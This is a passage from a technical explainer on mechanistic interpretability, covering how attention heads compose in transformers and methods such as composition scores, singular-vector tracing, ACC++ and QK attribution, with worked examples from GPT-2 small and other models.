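The architecture of the models studied by Elhage and colleagues also counts against pointer arithmetic, though not conclusively. These models supply position only to queries and keys, not to the residual stream, which rules out the straightforward version. However, a model may be able to reconstruct positions. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) constructs a three-layer transformer without any positional encoding that first recovers each position and then performs induction. This construction proves that suitable weights exist but leaves open whether training finds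 them.

A trained protein model offers some evidence that position can reach a query in this way. The model uses rotary embeddings, which also leave position out of the stream. But according to *Retrieval and competition* (2026), several earlier heads write information that identifies the protein's first position, and a later head uses that information in its query to predict the amino acid methionine there.

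### What complicates the algebra in real models

The four-term expansion relies on the residual stream being a sum and the score being linear in each of its two vectors. Real models add several operations that affect one or the other of these properties.

Layer normalisation comes first. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues show that one can merge everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices and biases without changing the model's outputs. The division is harder because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector, including the writer's output.

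If a researcher uses the standard deviations recorded when the model ran on a given text, the terms add up exactly to the score on that text, but they don't exactly predict the score after she removes the writer. Suppose d_k has length 3, w_k has length 4, the two are perpendicular, and both have entries that average to zero. Their sum has length 5. Removing w_k reduces the length to 3, so normalisation enlarges the direct part by a factor of 5/3, and the direct term grows even though d_k itself has not changed. Chen and colleagues, who keep the recorded standard deviation for this reason, describe their decomposition as "marginal rather than exact".

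A researcher can also change the model slightly so that the expansion holds exactly for the changed version. Catruna and Radoi replaced each standard deviation with a constant, merged the resulting linear operation into the weights and briefly trained the models further. In the two-layer models, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, went from 117.5 to 117.2, and the models' benefit from repetition fell from 4.13 to 3.67 nats of log probability.

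Biases leave the expansion exact, though they add terms to it. If b_Q and b_K are the biases of the query and the key, the score before scaling is

```
(W_Q x_q + b_Q)^T (W_K x_k + b_K)
  = x_q^T W_QK x_k + b_Q^T W_K x_k + x_q^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K
```

The last two terms are the same for every k, so the softmax cancels them. The term b_Q^T W_K x_k remains, and it does not depend on the query's content. Through this term, a writer can make a position attract attention from every later token. The product of the query bias with a writer's output varies with the input, so it can be worth keeping, although Chen and colleagues drop biases from their decomposition, arguing that constants carry no information about the input.

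Many current models use rotary position embeddings. These divide the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotate every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position, as *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes. In the dot product, the two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens:

```
score(q, k) = x_q^T W_Q^T R(k - q) W_K x_k / sqrt(d_head)
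```

For any given distance, R is an ordinary matrix, so the expansion into four terms stays exact. But the later head now has a different W_QK for every distance, which a method that needs a single matrix must account for. The key bias also stops cancelling, because the rotation makes its contribution vary with k. Some models rotate only part of each query and key, and *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the unrotated part can match content independently of distance. These differences also matter for induction, and *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) criticises several earlier studies of induction heads for neglecting the contribution of rotary embeddings.

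An MLP between writer and reader causes a more serious problem. Its output is one more part of the residual stream, so the reader's score still splits exactly into terms, one of which contains the MLP's output. But the algebra can't divide that output among the heads that fed the MLP. For example, a neuron might output max(0, a + b - 1), where a comes from the writer and b from another head. The output is 1 when both are 1 and 0 when either is missing, so giving the writer half of the credit, or all of it, is a convention.

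*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) found that composition through MLPs made this kind of analysis intractable in the later layers of its model. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the neurons' activations at the values they had on the text, which turns the MLP into a fixed weighted sum. Because the activations are held fixed, the result only approximately predicts the effects of interventions. They stress that it measures how much a component contributed, not what would happen without it.

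Attention scores can be expanded into a sum of terms, but attention weights cannot, because softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at all positions. In A B C A, the tag added 4 to B's score, which gave B a weight of 0.95 against three other positions with a score of 0. In a text of 512 positions, the same score against 511 others at 0 would give B a weight of only about 0.10, and B would need a score of about 9.2 to regain a weight of 0.95. A single other position with a high score has a similar effect. If one of the other three positions in the short sequence had a score of 8, the tag would raise B's weight only from 0.0003 to 0.018.

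An ablation can be misleading in the opposite case, where B already has a high score for another reason. If that score were 10, removing the tag would lower B's total from 14 to 10, but the weight on B would stay above 0.999. The tag would seem unimportant although it contributes as much to the score as before. Elhage and colleagues warn of a related problem with gradient-based methods, which measure the effect of very small changes. When an induction head already attends almost entirely to one position, the gradient there is tiny, so the token before that position can appear irrelevant. A researcher can calculate the weights exactly with and without a given term, but the difference depends on all the other scores in the row.

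## How can one find which earlier head a later head reads from?

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which makes 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. Each pair could compose through queries, keys or values. Patching all these links on many texts would be slow, so researchers first look for a shortlist. They can get one from the weights alone, by checking which earlier heads write into the directions that a given head reads, or by running the model on a prompt and checking which heads' outputs raised a given attention score.

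### Scoring a pair of heads from their weights

For the first approach, Elhage and colleagues proposed the composition score. It measures how large the products of two heads' matrices are relative to their factors:

```
Q-composition:  ||W_QK^T W_OV|| / (||W_QK||  ||W_OV||)
K-composition:  ||W_QK W_OV||   / (||W_QK||  ||W_OV||)
V-composition:  ||W_OV' W_OV||  / (||W_OV'|| ||W_OV||)
```

W_OV belongs to the writer, and W_QK and W_OV' belong to the reader. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if the writer writes only in directions that the reader doesn't read from, and it can't exceed 1.

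Unrelated heads also overlap a little by chance. If a reader's directions are unrelated to the writer's, the squared score averages 1/d, where d is the dimension of the residual stream. A typical chance score is therefore 1/sqrt(d), which is 0.5 in four dimensions and about 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues measure this baseline on random matrices of the same shapes and subtract it. In their two-layer model, most pairs of heads scored far below the baseline, and the K-composition between one previous-token head and the induction heads stood out.

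Their first diagram of these scores came from faulty code. The code moved the last factor of a matrix product to the front before computing the Frobenius norm, which preserves the trace but can change the norm. The resulting scores happened to be high for the link between a previous-token head and an induction head and to filter out other composition. In the corrected diagram, that link is just as prominent, but two of the induction heads also compose with a head that attends to the last several tokens.

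### The indirect-object task

To find out whether the score works in a larger model, one needs a case in which researchers already know which heads interact. Wang and colleagues provided one in 2022 with their analysis of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, on which Makelov and colleagues later tested their patches. After "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", for instance, the model should continue with "Mary" and avoid "John", the name that occurs twice. These heads play a part (3.0 means head 0 in layer 3, with layers and heads counted from 0):

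| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token head | 3.0 | attends from the second "John" to the first and marks the name as repeated |
| Previous-token head | 4.11 | attends one token back |
| Induction head | 5.5 | attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one |
| Inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | write a signal at the last token that steers the name movers away from "John" |
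| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend from the last token to a name and copy it to the output |

The circuit contains all three kinds of composition. The duplicate-token head's output enters the values of the inhibition heads, whose output enters the queries of the name movers, and the previous-token head's output enters the keys of the induction head. Wang and colleagues established the order of these steps with path patching, which changes an activation only along chosen routes.

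*Talking Heads* calculated composition scores for these heads. Pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than pairs with a random head.

### How strong directions hide a weak one

The singular value decomposition helps to explain this failure. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple components:

```
W_OV = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + ...
```

Each component takes the part of its input that lies along v_i, multiplies it by the singular value s_i, and writes the result along u_i. The u_i are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the v_i. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so a few components with large singular values can account for nearly all of it.

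Suppose an earlier head writes to a four-dimensional residual stream with singular values 3, 3, 3 and 1, and a later head reads only u_4, the direction with singular value 1. The later head's matrix is then W_QK = a u_4^T, where a is a unit vector.

```
||W_OV||  = sqrt(9 + 9 + 9 + 1) = sqrt(28) ≈ 5.29
||W_QK||  = 1
W_QK W_OV = a u_4^T W_OV = 1 · a v_4^T,  with norm 1
score     = 1 / sqrt(28) ≈ 0.19
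```

This reader depends entirely on the writer's fourth component, but it scores well below the 0.5 expected of a reader with a single random direction. Even a reader of one of the strong directions would score only 3/sqrt(28), or about 0.57. Scoring the writer's components separately instead gives 1 for the fourth and 0 for the other three.

*Talking Heads* applies this idea to GPT-2 small. Each head has 64 components, numbered from 0 in order of decreasing singular value, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest component of inhibition head 8.6. That component's composition score with the queries of name mover 9.9 is 5 standard deviations above the average for the head's components. Each of the other inhibition heads also has one component that composes with 9.9 far more than the rest do. In duplicate-token head 3.0, two components compose with the inhibition heads far more than the rest do.

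*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick) tests whether these components matter to the model by setting one singular value at a time to zero and running the edited model. The paper measures the effect with an inhibition score, defined as head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the component with the highest composition score usually lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, though it had little effect in head 7.3. These drops are small, but each comes from removing one of 64 components in one of four heads that do similar work.

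Another edit shows more directly why the strongest components can mislead. The intact model's inhibition score was about 0.7 on average. Keeping only the best-composing component of each inhibition head reduced the score to about 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04.

The components also partly indicate what passes between the heads. The researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that component 8.10.1 writes to. One sign made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and the other made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was repeated. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained no information about the names in the prompt, so this channel seems to carry a position in the list of names.

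Makelov and colleagues' objection to patching along a direction applies less here, because nobody trained these directions to change the answer. Copying the activations along them between two nearly identical prompts removed 97.5% of the correct name's lead over the wrong one and flipped the answer in 35% of cases. A direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised to change the answer removed 111.5% of the lead and flipped the answer in 45.1% of cases.

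### What the weights leave out

The method found no comparable channel for K-composition. No component of previous-token head 4.11 stood out in its score with the keys of induction head 5.5. A plausible reason is that an induction head has to match any token in the vocabulary with an earlier copy of that token, which takes many directions, while a signal like "avoid the first name" needs only one. Splitting a head into components doesn't make a link easier to see if the link spreads evenly over dozens of them, so a missing outlier is no evidence that two heads don't compose.

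A very high score can mislead too. The component that composes most strongly with name mover 9.9 is 8.3.0, which is not part of an inhibition head, and removing it lowers the inhibition score by less than 0.01. On web text, head 8.3 tends to attend to words that could plausibly come next. After "I am reading the", for example, it gave about 35% of its attention to a fitting noun from earlier in the text, such as "book", and about 5% to an unfitting one. Adding a large multiple of the component's output direction to the residual stream raised 9.9's attention to the same word from 9% to 12% on average, but results were inconsistent across examples. 8.3.0 may well serve some other task, yet ranking links by weight would put it at the top of the indirect-object circuit.

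A composition score describes what would happen if the earlier head wrote a certain vector. It doesn't show whether the head writes that vector on a given text, at which token it does so, or whether a layer in between cancels it. *Talking Heads* recovered much of the known circuit from weights alone, but it started from component 7.9.6, whose role was already known.

### Splitting the attention score on one prompt

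The second approach uses the same decomposition on actual activations. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, take a head that attends from position q to position k and decompose its W_QK:

```
x_q^T W_QK x_k = sum over i of (x_q^T u_i) s_i (v_i^T x_k)
```

Here u_i and v_i are the singular vectors of W_QK, which absorbs the scaling as before. The head reads its queries along the u_i and its keys along the v_i. A term is large only if the query contains u_i and the key contains the matching v_i. In GPT-2 small, each score has 64 terms, and the positive and negative ones partly cancel.

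Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms that sum to zero or less, treating it as noise. Suppose the terms are 9, 5, 2, 1, -1 and -2, which add up to 14. The last four add up to 0, so they count as noise, and the first two make up the whole score. On 256 indirect-object prompts, usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. Inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many more, as expected for a head that has to recognise any repeated token. The number also stayed small on 256 excerpts of ordinary text.

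Franco and Crovella identify which earlier heads a later head reads from by measuring how much each earlier head wrote along the selected directions. For name movers 9.9 and 10.0, they first did the same calculation with all 64 directions. Many heads in the middle layers had high values, and the inhibition heads didn't stand out. With only the selected directions, most of those high values disappeared. Head 8.6 then stood out for both name movers, and 7.3 and 7.9 stood out for 9.9.

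They then repeated the procedure backwards through the model. Starting from the three name movers, they kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied at least 70% of the contribution, then looked for the heads that contributed to those. They considered only cases in which a head gives more than half of its attention to one token. About half of the heads on the most frequent links in the resulting graph belonged to the circuit of Wang and colleagues (a precision of 0.52), and these links included about two thirds of the circuit's heads (a recall of 0.69).

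A head outside the known circuit isn't necessarily an error. Head 2.8, for example, which earlier work had not discussed, attends to the verb and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6. To check the links, Franco and Crovella subtracted the signal from the residual stream or added it again. With some exceptions, subtracting it made the model worse at the task and adding it made the model better, even though the edited vectors generally kept a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the originals.

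The trace explains something different from a composition score. *Talking Heads* selected one or two components by hand for each link and used them for all texts, whereas Franco and Crovella found that the relevant directions depend on the input. Their method needs only one run of the model, but it covers only heads, not MLPs, and it explains the size of an attention score rather than the resulting attention weight.

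### From the score to the attention weight

A head attends to a token because its score for that token is higher than its scores for other tokens. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) describes a method called attention-causal communication (ACC). It looks for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written into that subspace.

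The softmax makes this hard to calculate, so ACC replaces it with a linear quantity. The ACC poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines relative attention as the score of the chosen token minus the average score of all the others. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the softmax nor the relative attention. If a token gets more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention is positive.

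The reverse doesn't hold, because the average of the other scores can be low even when one of them is higher than the chosen token's. Suppose the chosen token scores 5 and the other three score 8, -10 and -10. The others average -4, so the relative attention is high, at 9, but the softmax gives the chosen token a weight of only about 0.05 and nearly all the rest to the token that scores 8. A component that slightly raised one of the two lowest scores would change the relative attention but have almost no effect on where the head attends.

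Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, present an improved version, ACC++, that uses the softmax itself. Its candidate signals are pairs of one earlier component and one singular direction of the reader. On the query side, the candidate for component m and direction i is

```
c(m, i) = u_i u_i^T o_m
```

where o_m is what the component wrote at position q. Each candidate adds a certain amount to the score at every position the head can attend to, and all candidates together add up exactly to the row of scores. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the token embedding, 108 heads and 9 MLPs give 118 components, which makes 7,552 candidates with 64 directions.

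Pairing components with directions matters because ACC chose them separately. If one head writes a relevant signal along u_1 and another writes one along u_2, ACC selects both heads and both directions, so it also includes whatever the first head wrote along u_2 and the second wrote along u_1. ACC++ can select only the two relevant head-direction pairs.

ACC++ ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input, so the candidates don't all look unimportant when the softmax is already near its maximum. ACC++ then removes candidates one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and recalculates the attention weight after each removal until the weight falls below a threshold.

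Removing signals cumulatively also finds redundant ones, each of which would seem unimportant if removed alone. But the procedure is greedy, so it may miss a smaller set that would have been enough.

ACC++ also deals with biases and rotary embeddings, which had stood in the way of earlier methods. *Talking Heads* could not calculate its query and key scores for models with rotary embeddings, since such a head has a different W_QK for every distance between tokens. Franco and colleagues move the bias and the rotation into the residual-stream vectors. For the query side, one needs a vector z_q with

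```
W_Q z_q = R_q (W_Q x_q + b_Q)
```

where R_q is the rotation for position q. Such a vector always exists if the rows of W_Q are linearly independent, because W_Q maps a long vector to a much shorter one. With a similar z_k for the key, the score is z_q^T W_QK z_k for every pair of positions, so one matrix and one set of singular vectors suffice for each head. Position doesn't disappear, however. It now affects the vectors, so the same output from a writer can have different components along u_i at different positions.

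The resulting circuits are much smaller than those of ACC. These are the averages for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and two other open models, Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2 2B:

| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Links, ACC | Links, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

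Most signals use a single singular direction. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the contexts in which it was strongest, then had a judge model test whether the description fitted those contexts better than random ones. The descriptions passed for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test separates signals with some consistent pattern from noise, so a description can pass and still be imprecise. Most signals in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, failed the test, which is a reason for caution about using the method on larger models.

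### Circuits that differ by prompt

Wang and colleagues described one circuit for the task as a whole. ACC++ gives a circuit for each prompt, and Franco and colleagues grouped these circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the prompt named the giver or the recipient first. For example, "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" names the giver first. In Pythia-160M, the groups followed the wording of the sentence instead.

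Many heads in GPT-2 small receive similar signals in both groups, but name mover 9.9 does not. In the example with Jack and Kelly, four heads write a signal at "Kelly" with the automatic description "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to". Together, these signals raise 9.9's attention score for "Kelly". This depends on the term of the expansion in which earlier heads supply both the query and the key. It also suggests how an inhibition head can turn attention away from "Jack" without lowering the score for "Jack", since the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

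When the recipient comes first, it can't be the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 receives more general signals about parallel structure. Averaging over both kinds of prompts gives a list of heads that is roughly right for each, but it may lead one to conclude that 9.9 always selects the name by the same rule. The two rules are tentative because a language model wrote the descriptions, but the difference between the signals doesn't depend on their labels.

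The circuits are also incomplete, because ACC++ can identify an MLP as the source of a signal but doesn't trace what caused the MLP to write it. The threshold for the attention weight is a heuristic that depends on the model and the dataset. The removal test concerns one head's attention, which may have little effect on the answer, so Franco and colleagues also ablated some of the signals in the running model. They often found a measurable effect on the indirect-object task.

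### Why use singular vectors?

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, so there is no obvious reason for a head's singular vectors to coincide with the features it uses, especially since singular vectors must be perpendicular and features need not be. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines when they coincide.

They trained a small network whose features can be observed directly. It stores 20 features in 10 dimensions and has one attention head, which should attend when the query contains one feature and the key contains another. After training, W_QK had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along these two features. The head has to produce a high score for this pair and low scores for all others, and a matrix that reads one direction on each side does that well.

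This result is provably exact if the features spread evenly over all directions. If they don't, the singular vectors are a version of the features corrected for their correlations. In a test with features about as unevenly spread as in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

In a larger version with 100 features, the head had to recognise 20 pairs, and all of them aligned with singular vectors. The features that the head needed also became perpendicular to the others during training. But each pair had a different target strength, which makes the decomposition easier to interpret. If two components have equal singular values, rotating their directions together gives an equally valid decomposition. In the example with the values 3, 3, 3 and 1, only the fourth direction is unique up to its sign. The post *formalizing composition*, which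 discusses the composition score, therefore requires a measure of composition to give the same result in all of these equivalent bases.

Nobody knows a real language model's features in advance, so Franco and colleagues test the alignment indirectly. If a head's features line up with its singular vectors and a prompt contains only a few of those features, a few singular vectors should account for most of the relative attention. In Pythia-160M, one to four were typically enough for heads in the indirect-object circuit, and this number fell during training.

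A few large singular values are not enough to produce this concentration on a few terms. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the concentration disappeared. Often the largest terms even came from the smallest singular values, as in the four-dimensional example, where the reader depended on the writer's weakest component.

This supports using singular vectors to start a search, but the evidence for real models is indirect. Some singular vectors may align with directions shared by many features instead of with one feature. A head may also use more features than it has dimensions, and when this happened in the small network, some features shared a direction. In such cases, a single strong term can mix several quantities, such as the character count and the number of tokens on the line, and the trace alone would not separate them.

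## Which encoded features make a head attend where it does?

The singular vectors of W_QK have no labels. In the small network that Franco and colleagues trained, attention scores were concentrated on a few directions only when the two tokens contained a feature pair that the head had learned to recognise. A concentrated score is therefore a sign that such a pair is present, but it doesn't identify the pair. A researcher can identify it by describing the residual stream with features that already have labels, or by choosing a quantity in advance and looking for the directions that carry it.

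### Scores as lists of feature pairs

Let f_i be the labelled directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, b its constant bias vector, and e the error, the part of a residual-stream vector that the dictionary misses. With feature activations a_i at the query position and c_j at the key position, the two vectors are

```
x_q = [sum over i of a_i f_i] + b + e_q
x_k = [sum over j of c_j f_j] + b + e_k
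```

Inserting both sums in the score and multiplying out gives

```
x_q^T W_QK x_k = sum over i, j of a_i c_j (f_i^T W_QK f_j)
               + terms that pair a feature with b, or b with itself
               + terms that contain e_q or e_k
```

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write an attention score as a sum over pairs of features and call this QK attribution. They sort the terms by size and show each one as a pair of labels, one for the query feature and one for the key feature. The algebra is the same as in the expansion by earlier heads, with features in place of heads. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) had already written attention scores as sums over pairs of dictionary features for the heads of the indirect-object task. Gurnee and colleagues used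 a similar method, with directions from probes, to study the heads that compare the character count with the line width.

The largest term in such a list is not always the one that determines where the head attends. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and a man called Tom, and the model has just read "Aunt" for the second time. A head gives the two names these scores:

| Query side | Key side | "Sally" | "Tom" |
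|---|---|---|---|
| bias | first name | 6 | 6 |
| an aunt's name comes next | name of an aunt | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 6 |

If the head can attend only to these two tokens, "Sally" gets a weight of 0.98. Without the smaller term the weight would fall to 0.50, while removing the larger one from both scores would change nothing. (The bias term does matter if the head could also attend to words that aren't names.)

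Kamath and colleagues compute the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but someone still has to search by hand for the terms that keep a head from attending elsewhere. One remedy is to decompose the difference between two positions' scores, as *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* does. In the example, the two sixes cancel, leaving only the 4.

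*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) separates general preferences from specific ones before looking at features at all. It studies a small model that writes simple stories, using a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder with one set of features for several layers. Let m be the average activation at a given position in the text, taken over the whole dataset, and s the difference between the actual activation and this average. The score then splits into four terms (biases omitted):

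```
x_q^T W_QK x_k = m_q^T W_QK m_k     mean query, mean key
               + m_q^T W_QK s_k     mean query, specific key
               + s_q^T W_QK m_k     specific query, mean key
               + s_q^T W_QK s_k     specific query, specific key
```

The first term depends only on the two positions and shows whether the head attends to the whole text or mainly to the last few tokens. The term that pairs the mean query with a specific key shows which tokens attract attention regardless of the query, such as the first names in the example. The term that pairs the specific query with the mean key usually adds nearly the same amount at every position, so the softmax cancels most of it. The remaining term, in which both sides are specific, is the one to expand into feature pairs. The interactions in this term were quite sparse, and on one example text a single pair was much stronger than all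 the others.

### What the attention is used for

A head can attend strongly to a token and still pass on nothing that affects the answer, so attention and output can be only loosely linked. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injects a concept into a model's activations and measures how accurately the model reports it. The injection changes both the keys and the query of certain heads, and each change contributes to the change in their attention scores. Over the full text, removing either contribution changed the attention weights by a comparable amount, but removing the keys' contribution had the larger effect on reporting accuracy in every combination of model and concepts.

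Kamath and colleagues use attribution graphs to connect attention with its use. A graph's nodes are the features active on one prompt, and each edge estimates how much one feature contributed to a later one. Earlier graphs fixed the attention weights at their values on the prompt and summed the contributions of all heads. This made the calculation linear, but the graphs didn't show which heads carried an edge or why those heads attended where they did.

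The share of one head in an edge is its head loading. For a feature s at the attended position k and a feature t at position q one layer later, it is

```
loading(h) = A_h(q, k) · a_s a_t · (f_t^T W_OV f_s)
```

where a_s and a_t are the features' activations, and A_h and W_OV belong to head h. The loading is large only if the head attends from q to k and its OV matrix also turns f_s into something that points along f_t. If the OV matrix maps f_s to a direction perpendicular to f_t, the loading is zero even at an attention weight of 0.9.

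This works for features one layer apart. Information can travel between more distant features through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 ways through each layer, one per head and one straight along the residual stream. Five layers give 13^5 = 371,293 chains, without counting the different positions at which a chain could stop.

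Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge crosses a single layer, so it can pass through several heads in parallel but never in sequence. Longer routes appear in the graph as a series of edges joined by named features, which also makes it easier to see what one head passes to the next.

The drawback is that contributions through MLPs are no longer linear, unlike in the earlier graphs, so an attribution through an MLP may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues also tried two alternatives. One trains autoencoders on the outputs of the attention layers. The other uses multitoken transcoders, described in Anthropic's online interpretability journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, as replacement layers in which every feature has its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. In both, errors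 built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graph.

### Induction with "Aunt Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The older attribution graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction. This edge shows that the model copied the name, but not what made it attend there. QK attribution and head loadings reveal two linked steps.

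The earlier step takes place at the first "Sally". Many edges run from "Aunt" to this token, and most connect a feature for "Aunt" with a feature for "the last token was Aunt". Nearly all the strong edges pass through the same few heads. In these heads, a query feature for first names interacts with a key feature for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". The heads serve the same function as the previous-token head in the simple account of induction, but content also affects where they attend. Position presumably matters too, since a text may contain several titles and the name has to be linked to the nearest one, but Kamath and colleagues leave this open.

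In the later step, a small set of heads at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" and turns a feature for "Sally" into one for "say Sally". Their attention scores come from a general preference for names and a more specific match with names of aunts and uncles. The specific match depends on information that can only have reached the "Sally" position from "Aunt", so this is K-composition.

To test the later step, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They scaled the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores. They left the values unchanged, so the name was still available to copy. When they removed the features from the keys, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

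This is good evidence that the heads use the feature to find "Sally". The edit doesn't test where the feature comes from, because it acts on the key regardless of what wrote the feature there. The evidence for the link back to "Aunt" is the attribution graph. The experiment also steered more heads than the mechanism seems to require. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many, probably because later heads otherwise compensate for the steered ones.

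Several feature pairs can also independently lead a head to the same token. In a variant of the prompt, the aunt is called Mary Sue, and the text ends with "Aunt Mary". A query feature for "Mary" interacts with a key feature for "token after Mary", while features for names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt", are weak.

The weak cross terms show that the head reads at least two separate directions on each side. If it read only one, every contribution would be the product of a query value and a key value. With query values of 1 and 1 and key values of 4 and 3, the matched pairs would contribute 4 and 3, and the cross terms would be just as large, at 3 and 4. Because the head uses separate directions, removing one pair in an experiment may leave enough of the score for the head to attend as before.

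A head can match quite abstract properties. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that attends from the second token of "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". The strongest pair joins a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as in literal induction. The attention pattern alone would hardly suggest that the head matches sounds.

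Two studies of how models produce opposites show why it helps to label query-side and key-side features separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). When Kamath and colleagues suppressed features for "opposite" on the query side of the responsible heads, the model predicted "petit" or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing features for adjectives on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examines a model that was trained further to make its attention sparse. On a prompt that requires the model to give "small" as the opposite of "large", features related to both "large" and "opposite" drive the key side. Although the two tasks are similar, editing only the queries or only the keys could affect them differently.

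### Choosing between answers

In another prompt, a user asks what year the Second World War ended and offers the answers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model picks B. The older graph again showed only that the "B" in the list contributed to the "B" in the answer.

Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to find a fairly small group of heads that carry this edge. The scores of these heads depend on a key feature for "correct answer". This feature interacts with the query's bias, so the heads generally tend to attend to correct answers. It also interacts with a query feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthens the tendency.

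Kamath and colleagues then edited the "correct answer" feature in the heads' keys, at the tokens from one option's text up to the next option's text. They suppressed the feature at B, and in two further experiments they also added it at A or at C. The model's choice changed with these edits. Adding the feature at a wrong option is a more telling test than suppression alone, because it should produce a specific new answer. With the same method, they also found heads that respond to whether two features fit together, such as "banana" and "yellow".

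The heads in this circuit read a "correct answer" feature that an earlier part of the model has already computed. The graph suggests that this feature combines a feature for 1945 as the end of the war with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. But the edges that bring in information from other tokens start largely at error nodes, which represent the part of the activations that the autoencoder doesn't capture. The attribution therefore identifies what the later heads read, but how the model computes it remains unknown.

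### Finding directions by contrast

Instead of starting with a dictionary of features, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a quantity they want to find. For each query q, they take a key k+ that matches it in this quantity and a key k- that does not, with everything else held the same. Then they average the products over many examples and subtract:

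```
C+ = average of q (k+)^T
C- = average of q (k-)^T
ΔC = C+ - C-
```

Here q and k are the head's own query and key vectors, so each matrix is d_head × d_head. Anything that does not depend on the match appears in both averages and cancels.

Suppose a head has two dimensions and stores two quantities, z1 and z2, each of which is 1 or -1 with equal probability. The query is (z1, z2). The matching key has the same z1, the mismatching key has the opposite one, and both have the same random second entry. Then

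```
C+ = [1 0]     C- = [-1 0]     ΔC = [2 0]
     [0 0]          [ 0 0]          [0 0]
```

ΔC has one nonzero singular value, whose singular vectors point along the first dimension of both the query and the key, where the head stores z1. In general, the left singular vectors span the subspace that carries the quantity in the queries, and the right ones span the corresponding subspace in the keys. Lee and colleagues estimate the rank, which is the number of dimensions in each subspace, by counting the singular values needed to reach 99% of the squared Frobenius norm.

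The result depends on how well the contrast is chosen. If the matching keys in the example also matched in z2, and the mismatching ones differed in both, ΔC would be twice the identity matrix, with rank 2, and the method would present z2 as part of z1. For the line-break heads, a researcher could compare line breaks whose width fits the current count with those whose width doesn't. The number of tokens per line would have to stay the same, or the result would again mix the two features, width and token count.

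A large singular value doesn't guarantee an effect on attention either. The trace of ΔC, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the average difference in score between matching and mismatching keys, before scaling. A component s u v^T adds s (u^T v) to the trace. If u and v are perpendicular, queries and keys still vary together along them, but this doesn't raise the average score of matching keys.

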